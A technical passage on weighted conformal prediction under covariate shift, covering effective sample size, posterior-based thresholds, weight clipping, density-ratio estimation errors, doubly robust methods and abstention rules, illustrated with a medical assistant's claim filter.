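The threshold is infinite when this mass exceeds α. At α = 0.1, the lower limit exceeds 10% when n_eff is below 9, so the threshold is always infinite. The upper limit is at most 10% when n_eff is at least 81, so the threshold is always finite. For α = 0.05, the two cut-offs are 19 and 361.

The result between the cut-offs depends on how the weight is distributed. Equal weights on a few prompts, with zero on the rest, give the lower limit. One large weight among many small ones comes close to the upper limit. The last row below shows this case, using the faulty classifier from the previous section.

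| Calibration weights | Effective sample size | Limits on the mass at infinity | Actual mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 general, 300 drug | 568 | 0.2% to 4.0% | 0.2% |
| 980 general, 20 drug | 41 | 2.4% to 13.6% | 3.4% |
| 995 general, 5 drug | 10 | 8.9% to 23.8% | 12.3% |
| One weight of 50, 999 equal weights | 294 | 0.3% to 5.5% | 4.8% |

The third row has an effective size above 9, but its threshold is still infinite at α = 0.1. A team that has the weights can compute S/M instead of using the limits, since the mass at infinity is exactly 1/(S/M + 1), the same as for an ordinary calibration set of S/M prompts. At α = 0.1, the threshold is finite only if S/M is at least 9. The ratio is 429 for the first row, 29 for the second and 7 for the third.

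In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove the same limits on M/S for a method that weights past prompts by their similarity to the current one. They point out that putting more weight on the most similar prompts makes the calibration data more relevant, but also raises the largest weight and therefore the correction the method must add.

A finite threshold may still depend on very little data. With 20 drug prompts, the standard weighted threshold for a new drug question is at least the second-highest of their scores. If the team had checked a different 20 questions, the threshold could have been very different.

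### Variation between calibration sets

The weighted guarantee averages over such differences. Lou and Luo measured how often individual calibration sets fail in a synthetic regression. The input X is uniform between 0 and 4, and the output is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation X, so larger inputs are harder to predict. The test distribution favours larger inputs. In each of 10,000 trials, they used 200 calibration cases to choose an interval from −λ to λ, with a tolerated error rate of 10%. They estimated the weights from separate data and calculated each interval's true error rate exactly.

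The usual weighted rule averaged 9.5% error, as its guarantee promises, but the error rate exceeded 10% in 42.8% of trials.

Lou and Luo's alternative selects a threshold that is likely to meet the target for the calibration set at hand. It treats the true distribution of scores as unknown and uses random weights to represent the uncertainty:

1. Draw a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1 for each calibration case, and one more for the unseen case.
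2. Multiply each calibration weight by its random number. Multiply the average deployment weight by the extra number and place the result at infinity.
3. Divide these masses by their total and find the smallest threshold with a mass of at most α above it.
4. Repeat many times and choose a threshold at least as high as 95% of the results.
5. Use this threshold or the ordinary weighted one without mass at infinity, whichever is higher.

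The procedure is a Bayesian bootstrap, so its random draws form a posterior over the score distribution in deployment. If a few cases have most of the weight, their random numbers change the threshold a lot, and the rule selects a higher one. The calculation also yields the effective sample size, which determines how widely the masses vary.

| Rule | Trials with an error rate above 10% | Mean error rate | Mean interval length |
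|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior rule without weights | 92.3% | 14.4% | 9.35 |
| Usual weighted rule | 42.8% | 9.5% | 10.98 |
| Weighted posterior rule | 5.0% | 5.0% | 13.41 |
| Weighted posterior rule, true ratio | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.09 |

The weighted posterior rule's intervals are 22% longer than the usual rule's and 26% longer than 10.6, the shortest length at which the true error rate is 10%. Its failure rate matches the intended 5%, but this isn't guaranteed, because the 95% is a posterior probability. When the weights were computed from the true ratio instead of estimated, the failure rate was 6.7%. The estimated weights probably did better here only because they made the intervals slightly longer.

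A safety margin allows for having few calibration cases, but weights are still needed to correct for the difference between calibration and deployment prompts. In a second simulation with a target of 40%, the posterior rule without weights failed in 28% of trials with ten calibration cases and in all trials with 250, because the extra data narrowed the posterior around an error rate for the wrong population. The weighted version failed in 7.9% of trials with 250 cases. With ten cases, which had an effective sample size of about seven, it found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials.

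For the medical assistant with 300 drug prompts, the posterior rule would set the threshold where the weighted error rate is about 8% instead of 10%. With only 20 drug prompts, the threshold would be at least the highest score among them.

Lou and Luo also tested the rule on PovertyMap, a dataset for predicting household wealth from satellite images. They treated one country as the deployment population, calibrated on the others, and estimated the weights from image embeddings. The target error rate was again 10%.

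| Rule | Splits with an error rate above 10% | Mean error rate | Mean interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior rule without weights | 29.0% | 8.8% | 1.53 |
| Usual weighted rule | 18.7% | 8.3% | 1.51 |
| Weighted posterior rule | 1.6% | 5.9% | 1.72 |

Both the weights and the margin mattered, since rules with only one of them failed far more often. However, this result applies to moderate shifts, because only 747 of 2,600 splits passed a screen for sufficient overlap between countries. Effective sizes in those splits were roughly 120 to 600. The splits also reuse data from the same nine deployment countries, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent splits would.

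A team that wants a guarantee without a posterior can raise the coverage target instead. Pournaderi calculates the required margin from n, α and the largest density ratio. To be 95% confident that the medical assistant's actual error rate is at most 10%, the team would have to set the threshold for about 6%, which deletes more text than the posterior rule does. This approach requires a lot of data when the tolerated error is low. With α = 0.05 and a largest ratio of 4, the margin uses up the entire tolerated error unless the team has at least 1,100 calibration prompts. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives margins from the large-sample distribution of the coverage error, so they are exact only in the limit of a large calibration set and less reliable when the effective size is small.

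### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap B with B. This prevents any single prompt from dominating the threshold, but the weighted calibration set no longer matches the deployment mix. With 980 general and 20 drug prompts, a cap of 10 reduces the share of drug prompts in the weighted set from 70% to 40%.

Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, measure the resulting bias as the average weight that clipping removes:

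Δ = E[max(w − B, 0)] = 1 − E[min(w, B)].

The team can estimate Δ without labels because the expectations are over calibration prompts. The estimate is 1 minus the average clipped weight, provided the original weights average 1. With B = 1, Δ equals the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which is 40 percentage points for the medical assistant.

In the worst case, the model makes an error wherever clipping removed weight. If r is the error rate in the clipped and rescaled calibration set, the true error rate is then (1 − Δ)r + Δ. To keep this below α, the team has to aim for

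r = (α − Δ)/(1 − Δ).

If Δ is at least α, it uses up the entire error allowance. The table applies this to the Gaussian shift of 0.10 standard deviations in 384 coordinates, with 5,000 calibration prompts and α = 0.1.

| Cap on the weights | Effective sample size | Bias Δ | Error rate to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 0 | 10% |
| 200 | 204 | 1.9 points | 8.2% |
| 100 | 266 | 4.2 points | 6.1% |
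| 50 | 361 | 8.2 points | 2.0% |

A cap of 200 nearly doubles the effective size with a modest loss, but a cap of 50 uses most of the tolerated error to allow for bias, so the filter has to delete much more text. The worst case is unlikely, and if the model does reasonably well on the clipped prompts, coverage will be higher than necessary.

Clipping works best when prompts with large weights make up a small share of deployment. In Pournaderi's example with the rare subgroup, capping the weights at 1 makes them almost equal, and the ratio of the largest weight to the average falls from 21 to 1.01. The clipping adds a bias of one percentage point, which the team can offset by aiming for an error rate of 4% instead of 5%.

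Tibshirani and colleagues clipped their random forest's probabilities after fitting it and did not account for bias. Wang and Goel instead cap the ratio while estimating it, which prevents a flexible model from fitting extreme values. The amount of data their guarantee requires depends on the cap, not on how extreme the true ratio is. However, the fitting problem can be computationally hard, and they warn that ordinary cross-validation may choose a poor cap because large weights make its results unstable. On synthetic data and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, their method gave tighter and more stable coverage than ordinary weighting when the ratio had extreme values.

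Clipping can't help when the prompts with large weights represent most of deployment. With 980 general and 20 drug prompts, capping weights at 30 raises the effective sample size only from 41 to 45, and introduces a bias of 10 points, which equals the entire tolerated error. Checking the answers to 100 more drug prompts would raise the effective sample size to about 240.

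## Errors in the estimated ratio

The effective sample size measures how much evidence a team has if its weights are right, so it doesn't detect errors in the weights themselves. Weights that come from a log or a classifier always contain some error, so the exact 90% guarantee no longer applies. How much coverage is lost depends on which prompts get the wrong weight and how the model performs on them.

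### Half the average weight error

Lei and Candès (2020) proved the basic bound in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, a paper on predicting how people would have responded to a treatment they did not receive. Let w be the true density ratio and ŵ the estimate, both scaled to average 1 over calibration prompts. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − ½ × E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

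where the average runs over calibration prompts X. Scaling doesn't affect the threshold, but without it the difference between ŵ and w would depend on an arbitrary constant.

The proof treats the estimated weights ŵ as the exact weights for a different deployment. Multiplying each prompt's calibration probability by ŵ gives a new prompt distribution, because ŵ averages 1 over the calibration distribution. For this new distribution, ŵ is the exact ratio, so coverage is at least 1 − α. The real deployment has a different prompt distribution but the same distribution of scores for any given prompt, so its coverage can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. This distance is half the average absolute difference between ŵ and w over the calibration distribution. The average is halved because it counts both the probability that some prompts gain and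 the equal amount that others lose.

As with the other general bounds, the team must estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration set. Lei and Candès also prove a bound on how far coverage can exceed the target. If there are no ties and the weights satisfy a moment condition, the excess is at most the same weight error plus a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows. When the weights have a fixed upper limit, that term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

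Suppose the medical assistant's deployment prompts are 30% general and 70% drug questions, but the team estimates 45% and 55%. The estimated weights are 0.64 and 1.83, when they should be 0.43 and 2.33. The average absolute error is

0.7 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30,

so the loss is at most 15 percentage points and coverage is at least 75%. The 15 points are simply the share of traffic that the team assigned to the wrong topic. To lose all 15, the filter would have to fail on every drug question and on no general question.

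### Weight errors matter where error rates differ

Lou and Luo derived a bound that takes the model's performance into account. Fix a threshold, and let r(x) be the probability that prompt x has a score above it. The true error rate in deployment is the average of w(X)r(X) over calibration prompts, while the weighted calibration set estimates the average of ŵ(X)r(X). The weighted set therefore understates the error rate by

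E[(w(X) − ŵ(X)) × r(X)].

Both sets of weights average 1, so their difference averages 0, and subtracting a constant from r changes nothing. Subtract the midpoint between the lowest and highest values of r. What remains is never larger than half the spread between them, so the error is at most

Δ_w × Δ_s,

where Δ_w is E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|, without the half, and Δ_s is half the spread in error rates. In the theorem, Δ_s refers to the threshold with the largest spread. If some prompts always exceed a threshold and others never do, Δ_s is ½ and the product equals the bound of Lei and Candès.

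In the example, suppose the filter has error rates of 4.5% on general questions and 14.5% on drug questions at the chosen threshold. With the estimated mix, the error rate appears to be

0.45 × 4.5% + 0.55 × 14.5% = 10%,

so the team accepts the threshold. In deployment it is

0.30 × 4.5% + 0.70 × 14.5% = 11.5%.

The loss of 1.5 points equals 0.30 × 5 points, a tenth of what the basic bound allows. With the error rates from the earlier sections, the two topics would differ by 13.5 points instead of 10, and the loss would be 2 points.

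If the team had instead overestimated the share of drug questions by 15 points, with the same gap between topics, the error rate would have been 1.5 points below the target and the filter would have deleted more than necessary. Errors in the weights cancel out if they are unrelated to the error rate. For example, a classifier that gives long prompts too much weight does no harm if the assistant answers long and short prompts equally well.

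No bound of this form can be smaller. Lou and Luo constructed a case with two equally common kinds of prompt in which the loss can be made arbitrarily close to Δ_w × Δ_s. They simulated it for 16 combinations of weight error and spread, with 200,000 calibration cases each, and the loss matched the prediction to four decimal places.

The full theorem is about individual calibration sets rather than the average over them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold whose true error rate is at most

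α + Δ_w × Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

Δ_shift is the effect of any conditional shift, which can be detected only by checking deployment answers, and η allows for sampling error. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the weights in the example and δ = 5%, the published formula gives an η of about 30 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about a million calibration prompts. Lou and Luo did not optimise the constants, and they describe a refinement that depends on the effective sample size instead of the largest weight. Even so, the theorem is more useful for identifying sources of error than for certifying a deployment.

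A team can't calculate Δ_w either, because that requires the true ratio. But it can compare error rates between topics in the calibration set and work out how much a given mistake in the ratio would change the overall error rate. If the error rate is 13.5 points higher on drug questions than on other questions, every ten percentage points of traffic assigned to the wrong one of these two groups changes the overall rate by 1.35 points.

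### Exploding weights

A source-target classifier for text embeddings has hundreds of inputs and often only a few thousand examples. With 384 inputs, a linear rule can generally separate up to 385 prompts perfectly into any two groups, even if all the prompts came from the same distribution. Logistic regression without a penalty on its coefficients then has no best fit, because larger coefficients always fit the training prompts better. As the coefficients grow, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the odds grow without limit.

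The resulting weights can make the threshold infinite. Suppose the classifier gives 999 calibration prompts a 0.001 probability of coming from deployment and gives one prompt a probability of 0.9. If the two training sets are the same size, that one prompt has a weight of 9 and the other 999 have a combined weight of about 1. A new prompt with a probability of 0.9 also has a weight of 9, which puts 9/19, or 47%, of the total weight at infinity, so the filter deletes every claim. Lin and colleagues note that small calibration sets make this imbalance worse.

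An infinite threshold at least causes no errors. Smaller overestimates of the ratio can be more harmful, because giving a few prompts too much weight may leave the threshold finite but wrong. If the model happened to answer those prompts well, the threshold will be too low.

The team can check whether the separation is real by testing the classifier on held-out prompts. If it separates the training prompts almost perfectly but does little better than chance on the held-out ones, it has memorised the training prompts, and a simpler classifier or a stronger regularisation penalty will help. If it separates the held-out prompts just as well, the calibration and deployment prompts really do differ, so the true weights are extreme and a more accurate estimate will be extreme too.

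### Flat weights

Stronger penalties, simpler classifiers and clipping all pull the weights towards 1. If this effect is too strong, or if the classifier can't represent the relevant difference between calibration and deployment prompts, the weights are nearly equal and correct for only part of the shift.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, is highest when all weights are equal, which is when the method makes no correction. Flat weights therefore look better than correct ones, as the table shows for the medical assistant, whose true share of drug questions is 70%.

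| Estimated share of drug questions | Weights (general, drug) | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 0.43, 2.33 | 0 points | 568 | 10% |
| 55% | 0.64, 1.83 | 15 points | 771 | 12% |
| 30% (no correction) | 1, 1 | 40 points | 1,000 | 18% |

Lou and Luo produced such a failure with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten classes. They trained a simple classifier that labels 84% of the images correctly, and used it to return a set of possible classes for each image. To create a shift, they resampled the test images to include more of those for which the classifier's probabilities had high entropy, meaning they were more spread out across the classes. The relation between images and classes stayed the same, and they knew the true ratio.

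The weights came from a logistic regression that distinguishes calibration images from test images. One version received only the ten class probabilities. The other also received their entropy, the highest probability and the margin, which are measures of uncertainty that a deployed system could log. Both sets of weights went into the weighted posterior rule from the previous section, which aims to let the error rate exceed 10% for at most 5% of calibration sets.

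| Weights | Splits with an error rate above 10% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.1% to 100% |
| From class probabilities only | 28.0% | 23.7% to 32.7% |
| From class probabilities and uncertainty measures | 6.5% | 4.3% to 9.4% |
| True ratio | 7.0% | 4.7% to 10.0% |

The 28.0% is the share of the 400 splits that missed the target, not the share of images with errors. The flat weights still helped, since without weights every split missed it. But no check for poor overlap gave a warning. The weights' effective sample size was about 80% of the calibration set, and the classifier's ability to separate the two sets was unremarkable.

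The ten probabilities contain all the information needed to calculate the entropy, so the failure came from the form of the classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products before converting the sum to a probability. An image with probabilities of 50% for shirt and 50% for coat therefore gets a sum halfway between those of an image with 100% for shirt and an image with 100% for coat. Its entropy is higher than both of theirs, but no choice of coefficients can make its sum higher than both.

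The experiment shows clearly that flat weights can go undetected, but it is weaker evidence for the remedy. Lou and Luo built the shift from entropy and then gave the better classifier entropy as a feature, whereas a team with a real shift has to guess which features matter.

### Fewer inputs and calibrated probabilities

Reducing an embedding to a few of its main directions of variation makes the ratio easier to estimate and protects against exploding weights. But it can also cause flat weights if it leaves out a difference that affects the scores. On Fashion-MNIST, the successful classifier had 13 inputs, compared with ten for the unsuccessful one.

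Coverage can stay close to its target even with many input variables. Lei and Candès simulated datasets of 1,000 cases with ten or 100 variables, only one of which affected the shift, and estimated the weights with gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Coverage was close to the 95% target in all eight settings. However, the shift was mild, with no true weight more than twice as large as another. Their method also estimated how the outcome varied with the inputs, which can protect coverage even if the weights are poorly estimated.

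Another correction is to calibrate the classifier's probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the prompts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 come from deployment. An overconfident classifier might output 0.99 where the true share is 0.90, which makes the odds 99 instead of 9 and the weight 11 times too large. To correct this, the team uses prompts the classifier has not seen to fit a rising curve from its outputs to the observed share of deployment prompts.

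Once the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the weight of a prompt equals the average true weight of all calibration prompts with the same classifier output. This corrects exaggerated weights but can't separate prompts that receive the same output. For example, with training sets of equal size, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every prompt is perfectly calibrated and gives every prompt a weight of 1.

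The largest weights also remain uncertain because few calibration prompts determine them. If the group with the highest outputs contains 97 deployment prompts and three calibration prompts, the weight is 32, but with two calibration prompts it would be 49. Recalibration can also improve the weights on average without improving the estimated error rate, as it did in Meghrazi and Li's experiment on dried beans.

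### Projection pursuit

*Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) replaces one difficult estimate in many dimensions with several in one dimension. It approximates the ratio as a product,

w(x) ≈ f_1(a_1 · x) × f_2(a_2 · x) × … × f_K(a_K · x).

Each a_k is a direction in the embedding space, and a_k · x is the position of prompt x along it. The method estimates both the directions and the functions f_k. Logistic regression is the special case with one direction and an exponential function.

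The approximation works well if a few directions describe the shift. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, the means of all 384 coordinates moved slightly. The ratio still depends only on a prompt's position along the line between the two means, so one factor describes it exactly. If the spread of every coordinate changed instead, the product could need as many as 384 factors.

Because the functions f_k can have any shape, the method can also represent some differences that logistic regression misses. For instance, entropy is a sum of one term for each class probability, so a ratio proportional to the exponential of entropy is a product of ten one-dimensional functions. The shift in the Fashion-MNIST experiment had a somewhat different form, but such a product could approximate it better than a single exponential.

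The paper supports the method with asymptotic theory, which describes the method's accuracy as the sample grows. A team with 1,000 prompts can't use that theory to determine how large its weight error is. A more accurate ratio also doesn't make up for poor overlap, as the largest shift in the Gaussian example showed.

### Coverage for a whole class of shifts

Instead of estimating one ratio, a team can set thresholds that work for many possible ratios. Cherian and colleagues build on a method by Gibbs and colleagues that lets the threshold vary with the prompt. For every function f in a class that the team chooses, it satisfies

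E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0,

where C is 1 if the score of a new calibration-type prompt X is at or below its threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the class contains the true density ratio w, setting f = w turns the average into one over deployment prompts, and coverage in deployment is exactly 1 − α. The team doesn't need to know which function in the class is the right one.

The simplest class assigns one number to each topic. The condition then means 90% coverage within each topic, so the medical assistant would have 90% coverage whether drug questions made up 30%, 55% or 70% of the traffic, and errors in the estimated mix would no longer affect it. Drug questions would get a higher threshold than general ones. With α = 0.1, each topic needs at least nine calibration prompts for a finite threshold, and many more for a stable one.

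For other classes, the method uses quantile regression, which fits a threshold as a function of the prompt's features. The regression minimises the pinball loss, which is 1 − α times the distance to the threshold for a score above it and α times the distance for a score below it. With α = 0.1, underestimating a score adds nine times as much loss as overestimating it by the same amount, so the best constant threshold is the 90th percentile. To keep the guarantee exact in finite samples, the method includes the new prompt in the regression with a trial value for its unknown score. It also needs a little randomisation, because otherwise coverage can be slightly above the target.

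If the true ratio w lies outside the class, the argument behind Lou and Luo's bound still applies, and coverage falls by at most half the average distance between w and the closest function in the class that averages 1. A larger class can reduce this distance but requires more data. If the class contains all linear functions of a 384-dimensional embedding, the regression fits 385 coefficients, while only about 100 of the 1,000 calibration scores lie above a 90% threshold.

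This approach requires the team to specify only a class of shifts, although Lin and colleagues object that the team must specify the shift explicitly, which they consider infeasible for prompts. The team has no sure way to tell whether the class is large enough. The medical experiments by Cherian and colleagues don't resolve this, because they drew calibration and test questions from one pool and so tested the guarantee without a shift in the overall mix. In each of 100 splits, they used 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, and the stated probabilities of factual answers agreed well with the measured ones.

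Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) also fit a threshold function with the pinball loss in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, but they let the unlabelled deployment prompts influence the fit. Their method, likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression (LR-QR), adds a penalty that involves the density ratio without estimating it directly. This is possible because the average of w(X)h(X) over calibration prompts equals the average of h(X) over deployment prompts, for any function h. The average squared distance between h and the ratio is therefore

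constant − 2 × (average of h over deployment) + (average of h² over calibration).

The constant doesn't depend on h, so the team can find which function is closest to the ratio from two sets of unlabelled prompts.

Joshi and colleagues prove that coverage in deployment reaches the target up to an error term the user can control. They report that LR-QR outperformed existing methods at predicting crime rates, classifying images from a benchmark of real-world shifts and answering MMLU questions. LR-QR is the only remedy described here with reported results on language-model answers under a shift. Those answers were multiple-choice, so the results don't show how well the method would filter claims in free text.

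### Predicting the errors as well as the weights

If every prompt has the same error rate at the chosen threshold, the weights don't matter. A team can try to achieve this by predicting each prompt's 90th percentile score and subtracting it from the actual score. If the predictions are accurate, about 10% of adjusted scores exceed zero on every kind of prompt, and zero is the right threshold for any mix of prompts.

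Lei and Candès prove that a method of this type is doubly robust. Under further technical conditions, its coverage approaches the target as the amount of data grows if either the weights or the predicted percentiles become accurate. The team doesn't need to know which one is accurate. If neither is, the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage.

Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) use a similar idea to estimate the deployment error rate in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*. For a given threshold, let m(x) be a model's prediction of the probability that prompt x has a score above it. Their estimate combines two averages:

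(average of m over deployment prompts) + (weighted average of actual error − m over calibration prompts).

The correction on the right averages zero if m is accurate, whatever the weights are. If the weights are accurate, it removes any error in m. When neither is accurate, the remaining bias is the average of the product of (w − ŵ) and the error in m, so it can be small even when both errors are moderate.

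For the medical assistant, take the earlier threshold with true error rates of 4.5% and 14.5%, and suppose the model predicts 6% and 13%. Over the real deployment mix, the average prediction is 10.9%. The calibration prompts, with the wrong 45/55 weights, add

0.45 × (4.5% − 6%) + 0.55 × (14.5% − 13%) = 0.15%.

The combined estimate is 11.05%, compared with a true rate of 11.5%. Weighting alone gave 10%.

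The full procedure, PredSet-1Step, repeats this calculation for many candidate thresholds:

1. Divide the data into parts, and compute m and the weights for each part from models fitted to the others.
2. Calculate the estimated error rate at each threshold and an upper confidence limit for it.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which the limit is below α there and at every higher candidate.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so the probability that the chosen threshold meets the target approaches, for example, 95% as the sample size n grows. The theory requires an upper limit on the density ratio. The gap from 95% can shrink slowly, because it is typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two models' error rates. If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3), the gap shrinks as n^(−1/12), so a thousand times as much data would reduce it by less than half.

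Qiu and colleagues report that PredSet-1Step met its target in simulations and on data about HIV risk in South Africa, where the labelled cases came from urban and rural communities and the target population lived on the edges of cities. They compare it with a doubly robust method that Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen published in 2024 in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*. That method chooses the smallest answer sets whose estimated error rate meets the target. Its sets are generally smaller than those of PredSet-1Step, but its true error rate may often exceed the target by an amount that vanishes only as the data grow. PredSet-1Step is easier to defend for a medical assistant because it is more cautious.

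### What finite samples cannot guarantee

None of these remedies gives a useful finite-sample guarantee for every unknown covariate shift. Qiu and colleagues prove that no method can, under the following conditions:

- The inputs and outcomes are continuous, with a joint probability density.
- The team has labelled cases from calibration and only unlabelled inputs from deployment.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both.
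- Every kind of deployment input has some chance of appearing in calibration, but nothing limits how large the density ratio can be.

Suppose a method returns sets of possible outcomes and, for every distribution that meets these conditions, has at least a 95% chance of producing sets with an error rate of at most 10%. Then, for every such distribution, the set for a new deployment input includes almost any given outcome with probability at least 85%, which is 100% minus the 10% and the 5%. Such sets contain wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The paper also proves a version for guarantees that average over calibration sets, like the one in weighted conformal prediction, and reports a similar result for discrete outcomes.

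When inputs are continuous, two populations can differ in a way too fine for any finite sample to show. Imagine that nearly all calibration inputs have an odd digit in their fiftieth decimal place, all deployment inputs have an even one, and outcomes depend on this digit. This is formally a covariate shift, because the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both populations and some calibration inputs, perhaps one in a billion, do have an even digit. But the team will almost certainly never see a labelled case that resembles deployment, so a method that must work here has to allow for almost any outcome.

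The theorem applies to continuous inputs, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for topic weights, which depend on a finite list of topics. Prompts are strings of symbols, so they are also discrete and the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. This helps little in practice, because most prompts occur only once and a team can't estimate a separate ratio for each.

A known upper limit B on the density ratio also removes the obstacle. The error rate in deployment is then at most B times the rate in calibration, so ordinary conformal prediction with a tolerated error of α/B is valid for every shift within that limit. For the medical assistant, B is 2.33 and α/B is 4.3%. The threshold is the 959th smallest calibration score, compared with the 947th for the correct weights, so the filter deletes more text, but the team doesn't need to estimate the ratio. With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 0.1,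 the threshold becomes infinite once B exceeds about 100.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) also uses the weights to give a finite-sample guarantee for bounded shifts. When the weights are known, the method keeps each calibration case with probability proportional to its weight, so the kept cases follow the deployment distribution. For the medical assistant, it would keep all 300 drug questions and about 129 of the 700 general ones, then set the threshold from these 429. Qiu and colleagues point out that the method requires either the exact ratio or a limit on how sharply it changes between similar inputs. Unlabelled prompts can't confirm such limits, because a kind of prompt with an enormous ratio may be too rare to appear among the calibration prompts.

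## When to abstain

Weighting can't make up for checked answers missing from the calibration set, so sometimes the right response is to give no answer or no guarantee. The medical assistant's team can decline to certify the deployment at all, or it can exclude certain prompts, such as drug questions, and certify the rest. It can make either decision from the prompts alone. The assistant can also withhold an answer it has written because the model's output seems too uncertain. That decision depends on the answer as well as the prompt, and often on a cut-off that was chosen using checked answers and needs its own correction.

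### Refusing prompts

Suppose the team decides in advance that the assistant will answer only prompts in some region A, such as general health. The remaining deployment prompts have the density ratio

w_A(x) = w(x) / (share of deployment prompts in A) inside A, and 0 outside.

Because the team decides whether to abstain by looking only at the prompt, abstaining doesn't change the distribution of scores given a prompt. The shift from the calibration prompts to the prompts that remain is still a covariate shift, so the weighted guarantee holds for those prompts. Let A be the set of prompts the team answers. The new weights are divided by the probability that a deployment prompt falls in A, but this constant cancels when the weights are normalized. The team therefore only has to give zero weight to the calibration prompts outside A and recompute the threshold.

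Lou and Luo prove a corollary of this kind for their bound with estimated weights. The decision to abstain may use the new prompt and all the calibration prompts, but no scores or labels. The bound then applies to the accepted prompts, with the weight error and the spread in error rates measured on those prompts. If the team refuses some prompts but keeps the old weights, the weight error can grow. If it refused all the general questions in the original example and kept the old threshold, the error rate would be 13% instead of 10%, because the easy questions would no longer offset the hard ones.

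Recomputing matters even if the team never explicitly refuses a prompt, because the weighted filter gives some prompts an empty answer, which counts as correct. If 70% of users get empty answers, an average error rate of 10% allows up to 33% of the remaining answers to contain a false claim. A team that tells users "at most one answer in ten is wrong" should compute that guarantee over only the prompts it answers.

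A team can refuse prompts with very large weights instead of clipping those weights. In the earlier example with a Gaussian shift of 0.10 standard deviations, clipping at 100 raised the effective sample size to 266 but lowered the target error rate to 6.1%. If the team knows the true ratio and instead refuses prompts with a ratio above 100, the effective sample size rises to about 320 and the target error rate stays at 10%, but 8.5% of users get no answer.

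*KMM-CP* includes a selective method that jointly chooses which prompts to refuse and what weights to use. Kernel mean matching finds capped weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the deployment inputs on average, without a classifier to tell the two apart. The selective method also scores each deployment input from 0 to 1, with lower scores for inputs that the calibration set can't match. It keeps the highest-scoring inputs, then recomputes the weights for those alone.

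The paper tests this on five sets of molecules, where the test molecules are the 15% farthest from the centre of the data. On average, coverage missed its targets by 24 percentage points without weights, 11 with kernel mean matching and 6 with the selective version, which still missed by 21 points on one dataset. But the selective version dropped half the test molecules, so part of its advantage could come from an easier test. That fraction was preset, regardless of the actual overlap, and the experiments don't include language.

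### Refusing a whole deployment

With topic weights, the team can use the number of calibration prompts in each topic to decide whether to certify. Bhattacharyya and Barber's guarantee holds for any given set of counts, because their proof only swaps scores within a topic. With classifier weights, the exact theorem averages over all calibration sets, including those the team would reject, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for the accepted sets alone. The team can instead base its decision on separate prompts from the same archive, or rely on the corollary above.

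In Lou and Luo's simulation with a 40% target, their weighted posterior rule refused in 93% of trials when it had ten calibration cases and an effective sample size of about seven. Each case had one input and four outcomes, the loss was the share of outcomes above the threshold, and deployment favoured inputs with higher outcomes.

Whether the rule must abstain depends only on the weights. At a threshold above every observed outcome, all ten calibration losses are zero, so only the mass reserved for the unseen case contributes to the loss. If that mass exceeds 40% in more than 5% of the rule's random draws, no threshold can pass.

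The unweighted posterior rule certified a threshold in every trial, including the 28% in which it exceeded the target. RCPS, which also ignored the shift, failed in only 5.7% of trials because its safety margin for small samples happened to be large enough to cover the shift. With 100 cases, the margin was smaller and RCPS failed in essentially every trial. Under a stronger shift, the weighted posterior rule abstained in every trial with up to 100 cases and in 75% of trials with 250.

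When a rule rarely certifies, its failure rate over all trials can be low even if many of its certificates are wrong. If it certifies in 7% of trials and fails in 5% of all trials, most of its certificates are wrong. In the ten-case simulation, no certificates were wrong, and the 95% interval for the failure rate among certified trials has an upper limit of 0.5%.

### Withholding uncertain answers

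Suppose the assistant receives 100 questions and the filter leaves a false claim in 10 answers. In another 40, the filter deletes every claim and the assistant abstains. Then 10 of the 60 answers that users see, or 17%, contain a false claim, even though coverage is 90%. The error rate among returned answers is called the selection-conditioned risk.

A team might decide in advance to withhold any answer whose claims have an average confidence below 0.6. If the rule is fixed in advance like this, the team can correct for the withholding simply by applying the same rule to the calibration answers, discarding those it would withhold, and setting the threshold from the rest. The prompt weights stay correct as long as the same model, with the same settings, wrote the calibration and deployment answers.

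A team that uses checked answers to choose the cut-off may pick one that looks acceptable only by luck. If it tries 20 cut-offs and each has a 5% chance of looking acceptable by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the tests are independent. The rule "withhold empty answers" has a related problem, because the filter's threshold, which determines which answers are empty, also comes from the checked answers.

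*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision to answer as a hypothesis test. It limits the Type I error, which is the probability of accepting an answer given that it is wrong. The guarantee holds for any language model and any number of labelled examples, and the paper proves an extension to covariate shift. On question-answering benchmarks, abstaining improved accuracy by over 40%.

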